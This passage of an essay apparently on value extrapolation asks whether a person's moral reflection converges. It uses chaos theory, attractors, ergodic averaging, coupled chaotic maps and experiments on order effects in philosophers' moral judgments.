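| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 | 0.00045 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

By step 20, one person cares almost only about equality and the other almost only about liberty. Measuring their starting points more precisely wouldn't help much, because halving the initial error delays the problem by only one step.

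A trajectory like this has no limit. When R is continuous, any limit must be a fixed point, and the logistic map has only two, 0 and ¾. Each step roughly doubles a small distance from ¾ and roughly quadruples a small distance from 0, so a trajectory that comes close to either point soon moves away. It can stay only if it lands exactly on one, as when someone starts at ½, moves to 1 and then to 0. From almost every other starting point, the trajectory never settles. A theory that defines a person's values as the limit of her reflection would therefore assign no values to someone with such a trajectory, even if she were the only person.

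If the theorist instead used a stated point on the trajectory, such as step 20, the choice of step would determine which value prevails. The trajectory that began at 0.3 is at 0.942 after 20 steps and at 0.219 after 21.

### Four kinds of divergence

People who say that reflection diverges may mean that it is chaotic, that it has several attractors with a stable end in each, that it drifts at random, or that the theorist has described it too loosely for it to have one answer. One way to tell these apart is to imagine running the reflection twice.

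| | Two nearly identical starts | Two exact copies | Does each run settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaos | Become unrelated | Stay together | No |
| Several attractors | Separate only if a boundary lies between them | Stay together | Yes |
| Random drift | Separate gradually | Separate gradually | No |
| Loose description | Depends on how someone fills in the details | Depends on how someone fills in the details | Possibly |

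If Ann's reflection about animals were chaotic, she would keep changing her mind however long she thought. If she missed a single remark in her first year, her opinion on any particular day would eventually differ from the one she would have held had she heard it, but neither opinion would last.

With several attractors, she might go through a period when a small thing could tip her either way, and then settle down as a committed vegetarian or a contented meat-eater. The rule from the three-person example, which takes v to 3v² − 2v³, has a boundary at 0.5. If two people start on opposite sides of it, at 0.499999 and 0.500001, the gap between them grows by about half at each step until, within 40 steps, one is very close to 0 and the other very close to 1. Two people who start at 0.6 and 0.9 both end at 1. Small differences matter only near the boundary, whereas in the logistic map they matter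 almost everywhere. Each person also has a limit, so the theory does give an answer, though the answer may depend on an accident.

Under random drift, Ann's view would shift a little in no particular direction, depending on her mood or what she happened to notice. Even an exact copy of her would slowly come to disagree with her. If each step moves a view up or down by 0.001 at random, the typical gap between two copies is about 0.014 after 100 steps and 0.14 after 10,000.

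The last case can arise without any instability in Ann. Suppose someone asks what she would think if she were "better informed and more compassionate". She could gain the compassion first and then study the facts, or the other way round. Each order might lead her to a stable view, and the two views might differ. The theorist could remove this divergence by saying which order counts, but would need a reason for the choice.

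Wei Dai's fifth alternative, in which trivial initial differences lead a person to very different outcomes, could describe either chaos or several attractors. Yudkowsky's "spread" also covers randomness.

### Arguments that the path matters

In ordinary life, people's values depend on accidents. Someone marries a nurse, moves to a small town, and comes to care about things she would otherwise never have thought about. An ideal reflector eventually reads every book and has every relevant experience, but the order can still matter, because early experiences change how people understand later ones. If Ann spends a happy year on a family farm and then reads the philosophy of animal rights, she may find the arguments sentimental. If she reads the philosophy first, she may find the farm unbearable, even though she ends up with the same information either way.

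Full information also leaves a lot for her to decide. Suppose she wants to keep her promises and to do as much good as she can, and these aims conflict. If there are no independent facts about value, learning more about the world won't settle which should take priority. With 20 such conflicts, each of which could be resolved in two ways, there are more than a million possible combinations.

She may also be unsure which improved version of herself to trust. She might trust one who had spent years living among animals, but distrust one with a vastly enlarged mind who wanted something she couldn't understand. If her present preferences decide, the answer may depend on when we ask, because people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else. If her idealised preferences decide, we need to know which idealisation produced them. We can't just look for a procedure that people approve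 of after going through it, because the cult would pass that test. Adding more checks doesn't obviously help either, because if a century of further thought could correct her choice of procedure, a second century might correct the result of the first.

These problems come mainly from loose description, but errors can cause trouble even in a fully specified procedure, as Armstrong's LessWrong post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* explains. Suppose someone revises her morality until it is consistent and she has no further wish to change it. Her original values influence the changes she makes but play no part in the rule for stopping, so when she stops, we know only that her final morality is acceptable by its own standards.

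Armstrong compares mistakes during reflection to noise. Someone who reaches a stable state by mistake stays there, so mistakes tend to end the process too early. His example is a person who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. Balancing the two is hard, and dropping either makes everything much easier. Once she has dropped one, she has little reason to bring it back.

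A small chance of losing a value matters much more if the loss is permanent. Suppose that at each step she has a 1% chance of dropping a certain value by mistake. If she can never recover it, she has a 37% chance of still holding it after 100 steps and less than a 1% chance after 500. If she also had a 1% chance per step of recovering it once lost, she would hold it about half the time in the long run.

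The danger here is that she settles too soon, which is close to the opposite of chaos. The post's suggested remedies include preventing errors and not going too far from the starting point. A commenter proposes that resolving an inconsistency should never make a person's morality less complex. But another points out that someone with separate moral rules for different races would have a simpler morality if she applied one set of rules to everyone. Most people would call that an improvement, so we can't judge from complexity alone whether she has lost something worth keeping.

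Yudkowsky raises the possibility that the definition of volition itself has several attractors. Programmers might write different first versions of CEV, and these could lead to different final versions, each best by its own standard, or to much the same one. He suggests that the AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one stands out. If several remain, he is content with any that gives people a good place to live. He adds that life is chaotic, so even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could affect humanity's destiny. That claim is about history, and it could be true even if each person's reflection were very stable.

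### What could pull trajectories together

Shared facts should reduce these differences. If Ann updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, the order of the evidence doesn't matter. If one piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by ten and another halves them, the odds end up five times as high, whichever comes first. Enough evidence also brings people's beliefs close together even when they start far apart. In the earlier example, Ann starts at even odds and Ben at 100 to 1 against. Evidence that is 10,000 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false brings Ann to 99.99% and Ben to 99.0%. Reflection should therefore shrink people's moral differences to the extent that those differences rest on different factual beliefs.

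Arguments can have a similar effect if people go back to them. Ann might realise that she dismissed the case for animal rights only because she was fond of the farm, and read it again. An idealisation procedure could require her to revisit every early decision in light of what she learned later. I think this would remove a good deal of path dependence, but it wouldn't help where each path gives her a satisfying account of why the other went wrong. The Ann who read the philosophy first may conclude that a happy year on the farm would have dulled her conscience, while the Ann who began on the farm may conclude that the philosophy would have kept her from seeing how the animals lived.

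Wanting to be a better person can also widen or narrow the range of outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

Some values may stay fixed even when reflection as a whole doesn't converge. Ann could go back and forth between equality and liberty forever while never doubting that torture is wrong. Her view of torture would then have a limit even though her evaluative state as a whole would not. A theorist could rely on the settled values and say that the remaining questions have no answer. The theory could still rule things out, but it may not answer the very questions that led Ann to start reflecting.

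The argument that Ann has nothing to lose by deferring to reflection anyway works only if her values are still largely unformed. The reasoning is that if all good procedures lead to the same values, she should want to know what they are, and if they don't, every end point is as good as any other. But if Ann already has firm convictions, she could give up something she considers worth fighting for and get the arbitrary result of one procedure.

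Computer models give some support to there being several stable ends. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a model in which every agent was certain to reach equilibrium. They found that it was still surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria, even with many constraints on how the agents deliberated. Because equilibrium is guaranteed, the model can't be used to test whether real reflection is chaotic. Other simulations of reflective equilibrium have also produced more than one end point, but they brought the agents' views closer together.

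### Order effects in trained philosophers

Experiments can test whether the order in which people consider moral cases affects their conclusions. Early experiments mostly used people without philosophical training. According to the "expertise defence" described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, the results therefore might not apply to trained philosophers. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three.

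Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then tried to remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read two cases in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. One was Switch, in which flipping a switch diverts the boxcar onto a side-track where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of the boxcar, or Drop, in which pulling a lever drops a person in front of it. Participants rated the action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral. The table gives the averages for philosophers and others together, and the effect size is the difference measured in standard deviations.

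| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

On average, people who read the switch case first rated flipping the switch as mildly good, while those who had just considered Push or Drop rated it as mildly bad. The philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as everyone else's, and the study was large enough to have detected even a fairly small difference between philosophers and others.

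Half the participants were told to think carefully, consider arguments on both sides and imagine variants of each case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49, but the order effect was no smaller. It was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on these problems or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift might be due to chance, but there is no sign that they avoided the order effect.

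The same people also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. On the first such problem they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 79% when they were described as deaths. In the comparison group, the figures were 43% and 83%. One proposed explanation is that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, because the wording had less effect on the second problem and experts presumably knew that the numbers were exact.

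A different result failed to replicate. In 2012, the order of the cases had also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. About 62% endorsed it after one order and 46% after the other. In 2015, the figures were 59% when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, a difference that could easily be chance. Effects on principles matter more for long reflection than effects on ratings, because people use principles to judge later cases. An accident that changes someone's principles could affect her for years, while a shift in one rating might be gone by the next day. One 2015 result did point to an effect on principles. When philosophers compared harming someone face to face with harming someone less personally, 22% of those who had read Push thought the face-to-face harm was morally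 better, against 32% of those who had read Drop.

Researchers also disagree about how general order effects are. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that order changes people's judgments only of actions they normally accept, and only right after a case in which they found the action unacceptable. The large shift for Switch fits this pattern. The smaller shifts for Push and Drop fit less well, though they could reflect something else, such as how people used the rating scale.

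These experiments are good evidence that order affects moral judgment and that a minute or two of careful thought doesn't prevent this. They are much weaker evidence that moral reflection is chaotic, because they record a difference after one or two steps and don't show whether it later grows or fades. They also compare averages, which might not reveal chaos. If moral reflection were chaotic, a tiny change would eventually change each person's conclusions, but in no common direction, so the averages of two large groups might stay the same. A consistent shift towards judging Switch more harshly looks more like anchoring, with people adjusting their second answer to fit their first.

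### Chaos in the brain

Moral reflection happens in brains, where there is better evidence of chaos. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence at scales from molecules to societies, and concludes that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour seem possible at every scale. The retina's response to a flashing light is one clear case. Below about 9 flashes a second, the response is the same for every flash. Above 9 it repeats every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 it is chaotic. During an epileptic seizure, uncertainty about the state of the brain doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether scalp recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise.

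AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) infers that even the best physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, wherever the original is chaotic. This seems slightly too strong, because the time also depends on the copy's initial accuracy. If errors double every half second, a copy accurate to one part in a million would last about ten seconds. But that is still far shorter than a lifetime of reflection, and doubling the initial accuracy would add only half a second.

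It doesn't follow that values are chaotic. The timing of Ann's neurons may be unpredictable when she multiplies seven by eight, but she still gets 56. AI Impacts makes a related point about computers, which are designed so that small physical disturbances don't flip a bit. The brain seems to have no such protection throughout, but some human behaviour is still highly predictable. Ann's values would be chaotic only if small differences kept growing at the level of her beliefs and commitments, instead of cancelling out before they reached that level.

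Neural chaos could still matter if her values had several attractors, because it would constantly produce small disturbances, and one of these might tip her toward one attractor while she was undecided. Her view could then remain stable even though her neural activity was still chaotic.

None of this research measures a Lyapunov exponent for moral reflection, so the idea that reflection is chaotic remains a hypothesis. A direct test would start the same person from almost the same state many times and measure how far her views had diverged after each stage. Nobody can do this with a human being, because she would remember the earlier attempts. Researchers could instead give many people slightly different starting materials and follow them for years, but it would be hard to separate the growth of that difference from the effects of everything else that happened to them.

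## What averaging does to diverging reflection

Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next June, but June's average rainfall is easy to predict. If Ann's reflection is as sensitive to small accidents as the weather is, averaging might make it predictable too. We could average over many runs of her reflection, over a long stretch of a single run, or over the final values of many people. People could also average their views with one another while they are still reflecting. Each method can produce a stable result, but that result may no longer represent the values of Ann or anyone else.

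The results below about formulas such as the logistic map, which takes x to 4x(1 − x), come from mathematics or computer simulation. Applying them to Ann is an analogy, because nobody has shown that people revise their values by any such formula.

### Many runs of one person's reflection

Suppose a thousand copies of Ann start with weights for equality over liberty evenly spaced between 0.300000 and 0.300001, and each weight then follows the logistic map. A set of runs like this is called an ensemble. The weights stay fairly close together for about 15 steps, so their average is close to any one copy's weight. Within a few more steps they cover the whole range from 0 to 1, and from then on their average stays close to 0.5.

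To see why, write the starting weight as sin²θ. Each step doubles the angle, so after n steps the weight is

sin²(2ⁿθ) = ½ − ½cos(2ⁿ⁺¹θ).

The copies start with slightly different angles, and multiplying these by 2ⁿ⁺¹ eventually spreads them many times around the circle. The positive and negative values of the cosine then nearly cancel, leaving a mean near ½. If the starting angles evenly fill an interval of width d, the mean is within 1/(2ⁿ⁺¹d) of ½. Here d is about 0.0000011, so after 30 steps the mean is within about 0.0004 of ½. With only a thousand copies, the mean typically differs from ½ by about 0.01.

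The same thing happens to copies that start close to 0.05, 0.9, or almost any other value. So if Ben starts at 0.9, the average of his copies also settles at 0.5. The two of them would seem to have converged, but averaging has removed everything that distinguished them.

Few of the copies hold the average view. At a typical late step, 41% of them have weights below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 13% have weights between 0.4 and 0.6. Someone who adopted the average weight of 0.5 would also abandon it on further reflection, moving to 1 at the next step and then to 0, where they would stay.

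Weather forecasters also use ensembles, running a model many times from slightly different estimates of today's weather. For the first few days, the average of the runs usually forecasts better than a single run, because some of the errors cancel. Later the runs spread out, and their average drifts towards the seasonal average. AI Impacts puts the limit of weather prediction at about ten days, and notes that beyond the limit set by chaos, historical statistics predict better than a more detailed model of the atmosphere. The seasonal average is a sensible guess because the day will have some actual weather for it to match more or less closely. Ann's average could be a good guess in the same way only if there were some fact about her values for it to approximate.

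If the copies' views instead drift at random, each moving up or down by 0.001 at every step, the average of many copies stays at Ann's starting view, at least until some of them reach 0 or 1. Averaging then adds nothing from reflection to that view.

Averaging is more useful if reflection pulls all the copies towards the same point and accidents scatter them around it. Suppose each step moves Ann a tenth of the way towards 0.7 and adds a random shift of about 0.05 in either direction. A single run ends up wandering around 0.7, typically about 0.11 away from it. The average of 100 independent runs is typically about 0.01 away. If Ben's reflection pulls him towards 0.4 instead, his average will stay different from hers.

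### One run over a long time

We could follow one Ann instead of making copies, and average the views she holds at different times. If she starts at 0.3 on the logistic map, her views over the next ten steps average 0.52, and over longer periods the average approaches 0.5.

The ergodic theorem, which George Birkhoff proved in 1931, gives conditions for this. There must be a probability distribution over states that a step leaves unchanged, so that if we choose the starting state at random from this distribution, the next state has the same distribution. The quantity we are averaging, f, must also have a finite mean under it. Then for almost every starting state x₀, the time average

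[f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ₋₁)] / n

approaches some limit as n grows. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have probability zero under the distribution.

For the limit to be the same for almost every starting state, the process must also be ergodic. This means that we can't divide the states into two groups, each with positive probability, with no trajectory crossing between them. The time average then equals the mean of f under the distribution.

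The logistic map meets these conditions. Its unchanging distribution is the one that piles up near 0 and 1, and its mean is ½. A few starting points are exceptions. Someone who starts at exactly ¾ stays there, and another person could alternate forever between about 0.3455 and 0.9045, which average 0.625. The probability that a randomly chosen starting point is an exception is zero.

The theorem may not apply to an idealisation procedure that keeps changing. In the earlier example of a weight that moves by 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, each crossing of the range takes almost three times as many steps as the last, so recent views always dominate the average, which swings between about 0.38 and 0.62 forever. Real idealisation might be more like this than like the logistic map. If Ann knows more at every step, she never returns to the same state of knowledge, so the unchanging distribution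 the theorem relies on may not exist.

Averaging over time also doesn't help if there are several attractors. If a trajectory has a limit, its time average has the same limit. Under the earlier rule that takes v to 3v² − 2v³, the time average approaches 1 for anyone who starts above ½ and 0 for anyone who starts below. The ergodic theorem applies to each attractor separately, and the starting point determines which attractor the trajectory approaches.

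*The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025) calls a system multistable if its starting condition determines which of several kinds of behaviour it ends in, and collects examples from physics, biology, economics and engineering. In some of them, the boundary between starting points with different outcomes is extremely intricate. One example, from Celso Grebogi and colleagues, has two variables and two stable end points, and its boundary is a fractal with dimension 1.8. If we can measure the starting point only to within some small error, the share of starting points whose outcome is uncertain is roughly proportional to the error raised to the power 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Measuring ten times more accurately therefore reduces the uncertain share by only 37%, compared with 90% for a smooth boundary.

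If Ann's reflection had a boundary like this, we might be unable to predict where she would end up, even if every run settled and we knew her extremely well.

### Averaging positions or averaging utilities

Suppose we place views about animal farming on a scale from −1, for keeping every farm, to +1, for closing them all. If 60% of Ann's runs end at +1 and 40% at −1, the average position is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

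This amounts to closing 60% of the farms, which Ann does not think is right at the end of any run. In some runs she thinks the remaining farms are an atrocity, and in the others she sees no reason to have closed any.

We could instead average the utilities that the runs assign to each policy. This lets us consider policies that aren't on the scale, such as replacing farmed meat with meat grown from cells. The numbers in this table are invented and assume that the runs' utilities are already on a common scale.

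| Policy | Utility in runs ending at +1 | Utility in runs ending at −1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close every farm | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Close 60% of farms | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Keep every farm | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Switch to cell-grown meat | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.84 |

Cell-grown meat wins because both kinds of run rate it highly, and we could never have found it by averaging positions. If it isn't an option, the best policy is to close every farm, which most of the runs favour.

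Partial closure can still score highest if people mind large departures from their ideal much more than small ones. Suppose utility falls from 1 at a run's preferred position to 0 at the opposite end, with the loss growing as the square of the distance. Closing 60% of farms then scores 0.84 in one kind of run and 0.64 in the other, for an average of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for closing every farm. With squared losses on a common scale, the average position is always the best point on the line. Even then, it is only a compromise and not the preferred position in either kind of run.

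Averaging utilities has drawbacks too. Someone has to choose a normalisation even though all the runs belong to one person. And if reflection is chaotic like the logistic map, averaging them won't recover Ann's starting point either. If each run's utilities depend only on its current weight for equality, her ensemble and Ben's end up with the same mixture of utility functions.

### Many people's final values

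Averaging over people instead of runs keeps what they share, while independent differences largely cancel, as they did in the sum of utilities. This helps when the differences are errors, such as people's deviations from the true weight when they guess the weight of an ox. But if Ann cares more than most people about forests, and still would after ideal reflection, her deviation from the average is part of the content of her values.

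Averaging doesn't cancel accidents of reflection that affect many people in the same way. Suppose each person has an 80% chance of favouring some proposal after reflection. If a million people's outcomes are independent, the share in favour will typically be within about 0.04 percentage points of 80%. If the correlation between any two people's outcomes is just 0.1, the share will typically be off by about 13 points, and adding more people hardly reduces that error. A population's wishes are therefore much easier to predict when the accidents that affect different people are unrelated.

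*Effect of noise on coupled chaotic systems* describes a similar result for a group of chaotic maps that don't influence one another. When each map's parameter fluctuates independently, the variance of the group's average falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of maps. When all the parameters fluctuate together, much as people who never talk to each other might be swayed by the same slanted newspaper, the variance stops falling once the group is large enough.

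People's moral judgments can depend on the order in which they read cases. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, the average rating for flipping the switch was 3.2 when people read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. If everyone read the cases in the same order, asking more people would make the average more precise without removing the effect of that order. Giving each order to half of them would produce an average of 3.7, but this is a better estimate of their reflective view only if the two orders distort it about equally, in opposite directions. If the ratings are distorted only when people read another case first, 3.7 still contains half the distortion.

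### Averaging while people reflect

In DeGroot's model, people average their opinions and do nothing else. Suppose Ann and Ben also reflect by the logistic map, which we can write as f, and each takes a fraction w of the other's next value. If Ann is at x and Ben is at y, then

Ann moves to (1 − w)f(x) + w·f(y),

Ben moves to w·f(x) + (1 − w)f(y).

Cencini and Torcini, in *Nonlinearly driven transverse synchronization in coupled chaotic systems*, study pairs of this form. Subtracting Ben's new value from Ann's gives a new gap of

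(1 − 2w)[f(x) − f(y)].

When x and y are very close, f(x) − f(y) is roughly the gap between them multiplied by the slope of f. Over many steps, the logistic map doubles a small gap per step on average. The influence between Ann and Ben also multiplies the gap by |1 − 2w| at each step, so the average growth factor is 2|1 − 2w|. A small gap shrinks if this factor is below 1, which happens when w is between ¼ and ¾.

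| Fraction taken from the other person | Average factor per step | What happens to a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Grows |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | Grows |
| 0.25 | 1 | Borderline |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Shrinks |
| 0.5 | 0 | Disappears in one step |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | Grows |

When w is 0.9, each nearly adopts the other's next view, so they mostly swap places instead of coming together.

Once mutual influence has brought Ann and Ben into agreement, x and y are equal, and both formulas reduce to f(x), the ordinary logistic map, which is as chaotic as before. A tiny change to their shared starting point still changes the result completely, so their agreement is not evidence that reflection has a stable end.

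The calculation applies only to small gaps between people who reflect by exactly the same rule. Cencini and Torcini found that the corresponding threshold correctly predicted when two maps would synchronise in all the cases they studied. But if the map has a sudden jump, the gap can nearly close and then open wide again before it closes for good. In long chains of such maps, the time to synchronise can grow exponentially with the length of the chain, even above the threshold. Hasler and Maistrenko studied a different pair of chaotic maps and found that, with one kind of coupling, a small mismatch or some noise leads to occasional large bursts of disagreement. Ann and Ben surely don't reflect exactly alike, so the model gives little reason to expect permanent agreement between them.

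### When a large group doesn't average out

Suppose that each person in a large group reflects chaotically and pays a little attention to the group's average opinion, but not enough for the group to synchronise. The average may not keep getting steadier as the group grows. The physicist Kunihiko Kaneko simulated logistic maps coupled in this way and reported in 1990 that, as the number of maps N increased, the variance of the average at first fell in proportion to 1/N, as we would expect if their deviations were almost independent, and then stopped falling. He called this a violation of the law of large numbers and attributed it to a subtle coherence among the maps.

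*Remarks on the mean field dynamics of networks of chaotic elements* later linked it to an instability in the average itself. If the average were constant, every unit would follow the same fixed map, and the long-run distribution of that map would have to reproduce the average. Kaneko fed slightly different averages into this calculation and compared the averages that came out. The constant average is stable only if a small change in the input produces a smaller change in the output. The logistic map fails this test because every setting at which it is chaotic is close to settings at which it is periodic, so a slight shift in the average can greatly change how the units behave.

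By 1994, physicists had a better explanation of what Kaneko had seen. The problem was the assumption that the distribution of the units stays the same over time (Tanzi, 2022, *Mean-Field Coupled Systems and Self-Consistent Transfer Operators*). If the distribution keeps moving, the average moves with it, however many units there are. Suppose the mean of the distribution alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. In a very large group, the average will be almost exactly 0.4 at one step and 0.6 at the next. The law of large numbers holds at each step, but the variance of the average over time never falls below 0.01.

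The effect also depends on the details of the model. *Stochastically stable globally coupled maps with bistable thermodynamic limit* (2008) reports proofs that it doesn't occur in weakly coupled smooth maps that stretch every small gap. For tent maps, which have a straight slope up and another down, Kaneko didn't find the effect in simulations where the units were fully desynchronised. Ershov and Potapov later found it, but much smaller than for logistic maps. Enough random noise removes the effect. So does updating the units one at a time instead of all at once, according to *Globally coupled maps with asynchronous updating*. Making the units different is less reliable. In one of Kaneko's simulations with varied units, the fluctuations first shrank as the group grew and then returned to their original size, which he couldn't explain.

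People don't all reflect at the same time, and their thinking is noisy, so ordinary public debate probably isn't much like Kaneko's model. An AI would be closer to the model if it extrapolated everyone's values in synchronised rounds, updating each person from the previous round's average opinion. If such an AI found that humanity's average view kept swinging back and forth, the design of the simulation might be the cause.

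The average can also be chaotic itself, even in very large groups. *Collective Chaos* (Shibata and Kaneko, 1998) confirmed this by measuring how quickly small differences in the average grow. According to Tanzi, the average's Lyapunov exponent can be much smaller than that of the individual units. If it were 0.01, a difference of one millionth would take about 1,400 steps to grow to full size, compared with about 20 at the logistic map's 0.69. The group's average view would be predictable for far longer than any one person's, but not indefinitely.

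Coupling can create new attractors. Tanzi describes a system of N coupled oscillators that researchers estimated to have about (N − 1)! attractors, or 362,880 for ten oscillators. These lie so close together that a small disturbance can move the system from one to another. Stronger coupling can also make the long-run time average depend on where the system starts. For example, three coupled maps that each double their value may have one long-run distribution when the coupling is weak and several when it is stronger. If people behaved at all like this, reflecting together could make their final views more dependent on accidents.

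### What averaging needs in order to help

When Ann's reflection kept returning to 0.7, averaging her runs worked because that process has several features. We could check any formula for each feature, but we would need evidence about people to know whether Ann's reflection has it.

| Mathematical condition | What it would mean for Ann |
|---|---|
| The runs deviate independently, with an average deviation of zero | Different accidents affect different runs, and no bias affects them all |
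| The distribution has stopped moving | More reflection scatters her views but doesn't shift them as a whole |
| There is a single attractor | No accident can commit her permanently to one side |
| The attractor depends on the agent | Ben's reflection can lead somewhere else |
| The average is close to a fixed point | She would keep the average view if she adopted it and reflected again |

An ensemble on the logistic map satisfies the first three and fails the last two, which is why its average is steady but uninformative about Ann. Relatedly, AI Impacts says that statistics help predict human behaviour when they don't change over time and the system isn't multistable.

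Averaging also makes more sense if there is a right answer to approximate. On Wei Dai's third alternative, each agent has values that are correct for that agent, but can miss them by reflecting badly. Several runs of reflection are then like several measurements, and averaging them can reduce error. On his fifth alternative, trivial differences lead to very different outcomes, and none of those outcomes is a mistake. There is then no special reason to think that their average is what Ann really values.

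### Keeping the whole distribution

We could record that 60% of Ann's runs end at +1 and 40% at −1 instead of averaging them. Yudkowsky's account of spread works like this. For example, he describes someone with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. He also suggests that Fred would probably write different AIs in different possible futures, even though today's Fred clearly doesn't want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. A distribution can show that most of a person's choices vary between runs while a few don't.

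It also keeps options that averaging would hide. We can look for policies that fit the values reached in every kind of run, such as cell-grown meat, or have delegates representing the runs bargain in a moral parliament. We could even pick one run at random. That would at least give Ann a set of values she endorses at the end of some reflection, though she might resent a lottery choosing it.

Keeping the distribution doesn't help much against the logistic map's kind of chaos. Ann's runs and Ben's end up with the same distribution as well as the same average, so we can't learn how they differed even from the full distribution. In more complicated systems the distribution might be unpredictable too. AI Impacts raises this possibility for the brain, where the distribution could itself change chaotically and cover an extremely large range of behaviour.

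With several attractors, the distribution does depend on Ann, but it also depends on how we choose the runs. Take the rule with a boundary at 0.5, and suppose our best estimate of her starting view is 0.502. We spread the runs evenly around that estimate and count how many end at 1.

| Width of the range of starting views | Runs that end at 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 70% |
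| 0.004 | 100% |

If the width represents how uncertain we are about what Ann thinks now, better measurement will narrow it, and the percentage is an ordinary probability. If we already know what she thinks and are varying her starting point to represent accidents that could have happened, someone has to decide which accidents to include and how likely they are. In that case, the 60% describes how often she would end up on one side under those accidents, not how confident we are about what she truly values, and there may be no further fact to be uncertain about.

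The difference affects whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose we must either close every farm or keep every farm, and Ann will settle on one side as she goes on living and reflecting. Acting now on the more likely outcome gives an expected utility of 0.6. Waiting until she has settled and then doing what she wants gives 0.9 if the delay lowers utility by 0.1. Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open until people have decided suits this case, even if no fact yet determines which side she will choose. If her reflection is chaotic, she will never settle, so waiting only postpones a choice that someone will have to make while she is still changing her mind.
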